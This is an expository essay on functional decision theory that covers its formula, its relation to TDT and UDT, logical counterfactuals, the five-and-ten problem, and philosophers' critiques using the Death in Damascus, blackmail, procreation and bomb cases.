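MIRI introduced functional decision theory in two papers in 2017. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), which MIRI announced in March, calls it a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) followed in October with a fuller account. According to MIRI's *New paper: "Functional Decision Theory"*, the longer paper was drafted first, and the Damascus paper came from material cut from it.

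FDT rests on subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Yudkowsky's calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune are an example. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, she would have written something different had the display been different. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. When an FDT agent considers a different decision, it imagines changes in everything that subjunctively depends on its decision function, and holds everything else fixed.

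The formula, with slightly simplified notation, is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is expected value. The FDT on the left is the act the agent chooses, while the one inside the brackets is the graph node for the output of the agent's decision function.

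| | TDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sets | The output of "this computation" | The output of its decision function for inputs P, G and x |
| How it works out the consequences | Cuts the node off from its causes and traces the effects | The same, using Pearl's "do" on graph G |
| What it maximises | Utility of each outcome times its probability, summed | Expected value of V |
| How it uses an observation | Conditions on it, as part of "rest of universe" | Uses it to select which node to set |

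Only the last row describes a change in what the agent does. The FDT formula has no counterpart to TDT's "rest of universe". If an FDT agent observes heads instead of tails, its probabilities don't change, but it sets the node for its response to heads rather than tails.

Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect with the version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see into box B before choosing. The Predictor, who is right 99% of the time, fills box B if it expects the player to take only that box upon seeing it full. Suppose the player sees $1,000,000 in the box, and would take both boxes if it were empty. An FDT agent calculates:

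Take only box B when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both when box B is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(The paper misprints the second sum.) The second figure is low because a player disposed to take both boxes would nearly always have found box B empty. The agent includes those cases even though it can see the money, so it takes one box.

Counterfactual mugging isn't among the paper's nine dilemmas, but FDT's formula implies that the agent should pay. Seeing heads doesn't change P, so paying has an expected value of $499,500. FDT therefore includes UDT's main advance over TDT. MIRI's *New paper: "Cheating Death in Damascus"* says TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations".

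The formula omits Dai's repair and chooses one act for one observation, as his original algorithm did, so the numbered copies would still set separate nodes and guess about each other. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version that chooses policies. They left it out to keep the explanation simple, since they think it matters only in some problems with several agents.

Another of their blackmail cases shows that refusing to update can lead an agent to accept a large loss knowingly. A blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly predicts this of a victim who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after it receives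 the blackmail letter and knows that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If the chance of error were above 0.1%, it would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such conclusions are odd, but they judge a decision rule by how its followers do on average.

An FDT agent also refuses to pay in some cases where an EDT agent pays. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner won't. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying would be proof that there are no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because its decision affects when the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. With termites, it loses $1,000,000 under either policy, and without them, a policy of paying loses $1,000 while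 a policy of refusing loses nothing. A CDT agent also refuses.

FDT generalises UDT only loosely. According to the Less Wrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, UDT treats consequences much as EDT does, whereas the published FDT formula borrows its "do" from CDT. In a note to its announcement, MIRI calls FDT an umbrella category that covers much, but not all, of what the versions of UDT have in common. FDT was meant to be easier to explain and to carry fewer philosophical commitments. MIRI's researchers tended to hold further views about updatelessness and logical probability, for which some versions of UDT were "perhaps our best concrete theories". FDT was thus partly a simplified presentation for philosophers, and MIRI did not consider any existing model entirely satisfactory.

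### What if a function had a different output?

Both successors depend on logical counterfactuals, as TDT did. MIRI compares reasoning about them to asking how the world would look if a different number were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Yudkowsky left this reasoning as a black box in TDT, and Dai assigned it to the "mathematical intuition" in his theory. For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct graph. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

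To get round this, they also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which involves no contradiction. But in Newcomb's problem the Predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine that model giving a different output, which brings back the original difficulty.

The "five-and-ten problem" shows how ordinary logic can lead an agent to choose badly. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It first searches for a proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

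Suppose there is such a proof. The agent then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. So a proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. Every step is valid, but the agent rejects the $10 because of a statement that is true only because the agent rejects the $10.

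The proof-based version of UDT avoids this problem when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy led to the best outcome, and would adopt it, which is a contradiction. But Soares and Fallenstein show that it can still misjudge other programs. In their example, a program always outputs "Low", although "High" would be best and "Medium" second best. The program provably never outputs "Medium", so it follows logically that "Medium" would lead to any outcome, including the best. The procedure may therefore pick "Medium" as the program's best option.

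In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. This was progress on logical uncertainty, but MIRI noted that it wasn't clear how to use it to calculate expected utilities for inconsistent scenarios. Knowing how likely a conjecture is to be true isn't enough to work out what would follow if a false one were true.

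Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty with logical counterfactuals "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and an FDT agent needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change. The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, but in the five-and-ten problem the trouble comes from what the agent can prove about its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey of MIRI's theoretical problems, explains the five-and-ten problem at length and leaves logical counterfactuals an open question.

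### Dai's later doubts

MIRI last updated its announcement of the Damascus paper in November 2019, to report that a journal had accepted a revised version. By 2023, Dai viewed the whole approach less favourably. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai 2023), he wrote that he wasn't sure UDT was "even on the right track". He also suggested that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have taken more interest in the claim that UDT had uncovered a whole set of new problems.

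He listed seven problems, and as far as he knew nobody had definitively solved any of them. One was how to define logical counterfactuals and whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions. Another was how humans should reason about whether their decisions match anyone else's, since UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and humans can't.

A third was close to the Prisoner's Dilemma Dai had put to Yudkowsky in 2009. If agents meet in random pairs and most of them run TDT or UDT, a few hidden CDT agents do better. A commenter replied that an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe that its choices match theirs. But Dai concluded that a CDT agent in this position has no reason to become more like a UDT agent. This was more damaging, because Yudkowsky's main argument against CDT had been that a CDT agent would want to replace its own decision procedure.

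Dai soon softened his criticism of MIRI, recalling that it had sent him drafts and he hadn't objected to how they presented FDT. He wrote that UDT had looked like a clear advance in the early days because it seemed to solve several problems at once. But he largely kept his doubts about UDT. One researcher told him that later work had supported the intuition behind it, though not the old attempts to formalise it, and took him to be suggesting that UDT "might have been the wrong turn entirely". Dai replied that this was a bit stronger than he would put it, "but basically yes". In November 2025 he linked to his original 2009 post again in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to get others to recognise.

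## What academic philosophers said

Academic decision theorists paid very little attention to the 2010 monograph. Soares and Levinstein mention TDT in only one sentence. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), by the philosopher Alexander Kocurek, cites both of the papers that introduced FDT but not the monograph. Philosophers and MIRI argued mostly about FDT.

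### Death in Damascus

Soares and Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* at a workshop in Seattle in May 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published it in May 2020. Its central case adapts a puzzle that Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in 1978. You are in Damascus when Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000, and you die only if you and Death are in the same city. Yesterday, Death predicted which city you would be in and chose that one. His predictions are never wrong, and he can't change his plans.

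A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed. If it is sure it will stay, it expects Death in Damascus and would rather flee. If it is sure it will flee, it would rather stay. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, has the agent deliberate in stages. Suppose it begins 90% sure that it will stay:

Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

Flee: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

The result makes fleeing more likely, which makes Aleppo look more dangerous, so the agent recalculates. It stops when the two options are worth the same, at a 50.05% chance of staying. Joyce then permits either choice. Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent decides by tossing a mental coin with that bias, and that Death can predict the toss too. The agent therefore pays the $1 almost half the time and always dies. An FDT agent reasons that Death's prediction will match whatever it decides, so it will die in either city. It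 therefore stays and keeps the dollar.

The gain here is only a dollar, but it is larger in two variants. In one, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free and you can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which gives you a 50% chance of surviving. A CDT agent values the coin at $499 and doesn't buy it, because it always expects at least one of the cities to be worth $500 or more. An FDT agent compares $499 with certain death and buys the coin.

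The other variant adds a trip up Mount Olympus for $1,001. Anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Travel to Aleppo is free again, and the payoffs in dollars are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing pays less than going to either city, wherever Death is, so a CDT agent never climbs and dies in one of the cities with nothing. An FDT agent compares only the outcomes on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, because Death will be wherever it goes, so it climbs and gets $500.

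Agents who follow evidential decision theory (EDT) do just as well in all three cases, so Soares and Levinstein rely on other examples, such as the termite letter, to show that functional decision theory (FDT) is better than EDT. Many causal decision theorists, including Kocurek, also reject the intended verdicts, though Kocurek grants them for the sake of argument.

### A rejected paper and its precursors

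Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper had less success. Wolfgang Schwarz wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he had refereed it for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The paper had already been revised once, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published parts of his report to explain why FDT "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy", a question he kept separate from his reasons for thinking the theory false.

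He didn't fault the paper for failing to convince him, since few published papers do. He agreed that it made a significant point, but found it unclear, poorly connected to earlier work and short on coherent arguments for its main claims.

One complaint concerns what "would" happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose box B is empty. In ordinary English, a player who took only that box would get nothing, but Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if the player would find a million dollars. Elsewhere they ask what would be in the box if FDT recommended taking it alone, which is a different question. In blackmail cases, the two questions concern entirely different situations. FDT favours refusing because the blackmailer would then probably make no threat, but an agent who receives no threat has nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop the claims about acts and discuss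 only what FDT recommends.

Schwarz also thought they treated rival theories carelessly. They claimed that a theorem by Joyce, which derives CDT's formula from more basic rules about preference, could easily be adapted to FDT. Schwarz replied that the theorem assumes that an agent who supposes an act also supposes that the act happens, and that blackmail cases violate this assumption. Philosophers also do not agree that CDT and EDT are both faulty. Schwarz knew of no case where CDT, properly stated, gave a bad answer, and he suspected that Ahmed thought the same of EDT.

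Schwarz denied that the journal had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. Leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he thought this paper could probably have been published after more revision. He saw its presentation as a large part of the problem, and the success of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends the same theory, suggests he was right.

He also complained that the paper didn't mention two similar theories, David Gauthier's in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". Cases like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin had motivated both. Soares and Levinstein do cite Gauthier, along with Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn.

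In a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz traces such theories to the idea of binding yourself to one-box before the Predictor examines you. Spohn thinks we should all do this, even if we don't expect to meet a Predictor, and presents the result as a form of CDT. Fisher's theory and Meacham's 2010 "cohesive expected utility theory" belong to a family that goes further, in which agents deliberately choose what successful agents are disposed to choose rather than blindly carrying out an earlier commitment.

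FDT differs from a theory of dispositions because it concerns a function that many agents may compute. A theory of dispositions doesn't need logical counterfactuals, since an agent can imagine having another disposition without contradiction. FDT does need them, but it takes account of everyone who computes the same function, including people the agent's own disposition could never affect.

### Does earning more make a choice rational?

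Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational sometimes pays, which is how two-boxers explain the one-boxers' wealth.

Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent both see $1,000,000 in box B, the CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and the FDT agent with $1,000,000. If both see an empty box, the CDT agent gets $1,000 and the FDT agent gets nothing. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent finds the box full. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but then the best design depends on the environment.

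Schwarz's example is Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills box B if it finds that the player would two-box in the original Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty if the player would one-box. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so people disposed to two-box in the original get $1,001,000 and people disposed to one-box get $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think either problem is more far-fetched than the other.

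Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to exclude such cases by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. The monograph's decision-determined problems served the same purpose. The Revenge isn't fair in this sense, because the demon responds to a choice in a different dilemma. If the player really will face both problems, the monograph's definition lets the case in, but an FDT agent that knows this can adapt. With perfect predictors, its total winnings would be:

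One-box in Newcomb's problem: $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000

Two-box in Newcomb's problem: $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000

It would therefore two-box in both cases. Its disposition to one-box hurts it only when the demon punishes it for a choice it doesn't expect to make.

Schwarz's deeper objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares have no neutral definition of fairness. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the payoff depends on what is in box B, which the player can't control. The moral philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), similarly argues that supporters of each theory think their own choice has the highest expected utility, but disagree about how to calculate it.

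Replying to MacAskill, Demski conceded that the FDT paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining fairness in a precise setting. He suggested using a one-player game drawn as a tree of choices and chance events. UDT chooses the plan with the highest expected value at the start of the game, whereas CDT requires each choice to be the best from that point on. In this setting, the claim that UDT earns the most is precise and true. But it won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who denies that a later choice should be judged by the probabilities at the start.

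MacAskill tested this standard with an example about choosing a sandwich. Someone expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill thought that a theory based on the earlier probabilities would recommend avocado. Demski replied that the theory recommends hummus, because the best plan at the start was to eat whichever turned out to taste better. Demski is right about this, since Dai's urn example had already shown that a UDT agent can learn from what it observes.

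MacAskill also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the question of which acts are right with the question of what sort of agent it is best to be. He would use CDT to answer both. It may be right to defect in a particular Prisoner's Dilemma but still best to be someone who cooperates, if other people can tell what you are like. Demski answered that in many problems CDT would then recommend building agents that follow FDT, as FDT itself would. This is not a problem for MacAskill's view, since an act can be wrong even if it comes from the best character to have.

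Schwarz prefers to change what the agent wants. Suppose two clones each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that clone goes free and the other gets ten years. A clone that cares equally about both sentences never does worse by staying silent, and does better if the other is silent too. Similarly, a proud CDT agent that would rather be ruined than pay would deter blackmailers. Such agents still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never comes up. A commenter on Schwarz's later post disagreed, saying people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character. Schwarz granted that Newcomblike problems might be common if people cared only about money or prison years, but said people also care about integrity, reputation and one another.

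Some philosophers give more weight to success as a test of a decision theory. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Preston Greene argues that the money EDT agents win in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't carry over to other problems. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about EDT.

### Procreation and the bomb

Schwarz finds some of FDT's advice "insane". Suppose a blackmailer can ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know you'll never be in this position again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this no longer matters, because you are already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

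In his procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent in his position has no children and a much better life.

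One commenter argued that the story fails if every ancestor made exactly the same choice for the same reason, because the first in the line would have had no such reason. The commenter added that if the match is imperfect, FDT still makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz said he had meant the imperfect version, and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. Among people who exist, those who decline to have children do better. FDT agents can do better only if the average also includes people who were never born and counts not existing as a loss to them. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post, quotes a defender called Heighn who accepts the same conclusion in a harsher case, in which FDT agents cut off their own legs because they otherwise wouldn't exist.

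MacAskill's bomb case avoids questions about existence. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you, having decided to put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying she had predicted Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

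FDT says to take Left. If V is how bad it would be to burn, measured in dollars, the two policies have these average costs before the prediction:

Take Left: V ÷ 10²⁴

Take Right: about $100

Taking Left is cheaper unless V is more than $10²⁶. But once you can see the bomb, Left costs you V for certain and Right costs $100. MacAskill proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know exactly what each act's payoff will be, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. CDT and EDT both satisfy this principle here, since they recommend Right.

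Demski compared MacAskill to someone who criticises a good betting strategy because it occasionally loses. Agents that take Left will almost never see a bomb, and Demski thinks a decision problem should include the process that puts agents in it. His comparison explains why it is better to be an agent that takes Left, but it fails at the moment of choice, because a gambler who has lost can't withdraw the bet, whereas an agent who sees the bomb can still pay $100 and live. MacAskill thinks this difference is decisive, and FDT's defenders have to say it is irrelevant.

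Other commenters asked what the simulation had seen. If it saw no bomb, under UDT you should also take Right when there is one, and the disagreement disappears. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes this ambiguity by specifying that the predictor asked what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

In that version you might be the simulation yourself, in which case taking Left harms nobody and saves the real you $100. dxu, a defender of FDT, had answered Schwarz's blackmail case similarly, arguing that a person who refuses to pay is probably only a hypothetical version of the victim. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. One commenter on MacAskill's post thought that a selfish person who might be a simulation should still take Right, since only the real person can burn. The commenter saw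 this as a limit on using UDT for humans but not for AI, which need not have such selfish values.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right if the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. But MacAskill says his predictor ran a simulation, so he accepts this dependence and still denies that it is a reason to burn.

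### Which function does an agent compute?

MacAskill's third objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if they use it as we do. The physical facts are the same either way, so MacAskill concludes that the answer depends on how we interpret the display. Whether a predictor ran your algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and so would FDT's advice.

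A looser definition of running an algorithm has the opposite problem. If any process that can be mapped onto an algorithm counts as running it, part of the US economy might be running an agent's algorithm. An agent that imagined its algorithm giving a different output would then have to imagine a different economy.

Demski granted that this was a big challenge and that a good account must not have such consequences. But he thought we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer. He also suggested treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities. His first answer works only for people who think minds are computations. The second gives up the idea that an agent must discover the one correct graph, and leaves open which graphs would be reasonable. Soares and Levinstein faced the same difficulty with a button that kills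 all psychopaths. They said it is "less clear" how to model the case, and assumed that a person's decision algorithm determines whether they are a psychopath. One could instead model psychopathy as a fixed condition that influences the choice.

Many predictors don't run anyone's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, though the usual case for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the Predictor works. Demski replies that FDT's supporters might accept two-boxing against such a weak predictor. Demski's alternative is that if a tenth of Scots shared a childhood influence on their choice, one of them who imagined choosing differently might also have to imagine the others doing so.

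*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay by a blogger who leans towards CDT, sharpens the objection. One predictor tests for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. Another runs simulations that are just as accurate and go wrong in the same cases, so the two always make the same prediction. But an FDT agent takes both boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second. The blogger thinks the method obviously can't matter if the predictions never differ. CDT and EDT agents treat the two predictors alike. A defender of FDT has to reject the blogger's principle, because the theory relies on treating genes differently from simulations to recommend both chewing the gum and taking one box.

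Kocurek addresses the related problem that FDT asks agents to suppose mathematical impossibilities. He points out that "my decision algorithm" can mean either one particular function or whichever function the speaker turns out to have. On the second reading, "if my algorithm recommended one box" describes an ordinary possibility, because the speaker might have had another algorithm. The impossibility arises only for an agent that is certain which function it runs and stays certain whatever output it imagines. Few humans have that certainty, but an AI that can read its own source code might.

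For such agents, Kocurek suggests treating the supposition as a shift in what the agent's words mean. Schwarz had worried that supposing an impossibility would break the rules of probability. Kocurek replies that a theorist can apply those rules in ordinary logic while describing an agent that reasons in another logic. He admits that the proposal is incomplete because it doesn't settle which reinterpretations are reasonable. It also doesn't answer MacAskill, because Kocurek assumes that each agent has a decision algorithm.

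According to the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. The blogger first counted Levinstein as a supporter but later corrected this. This is one blogger's tally, not a survey, but even Kocurek, who defends FDT on one point, supports CDT.
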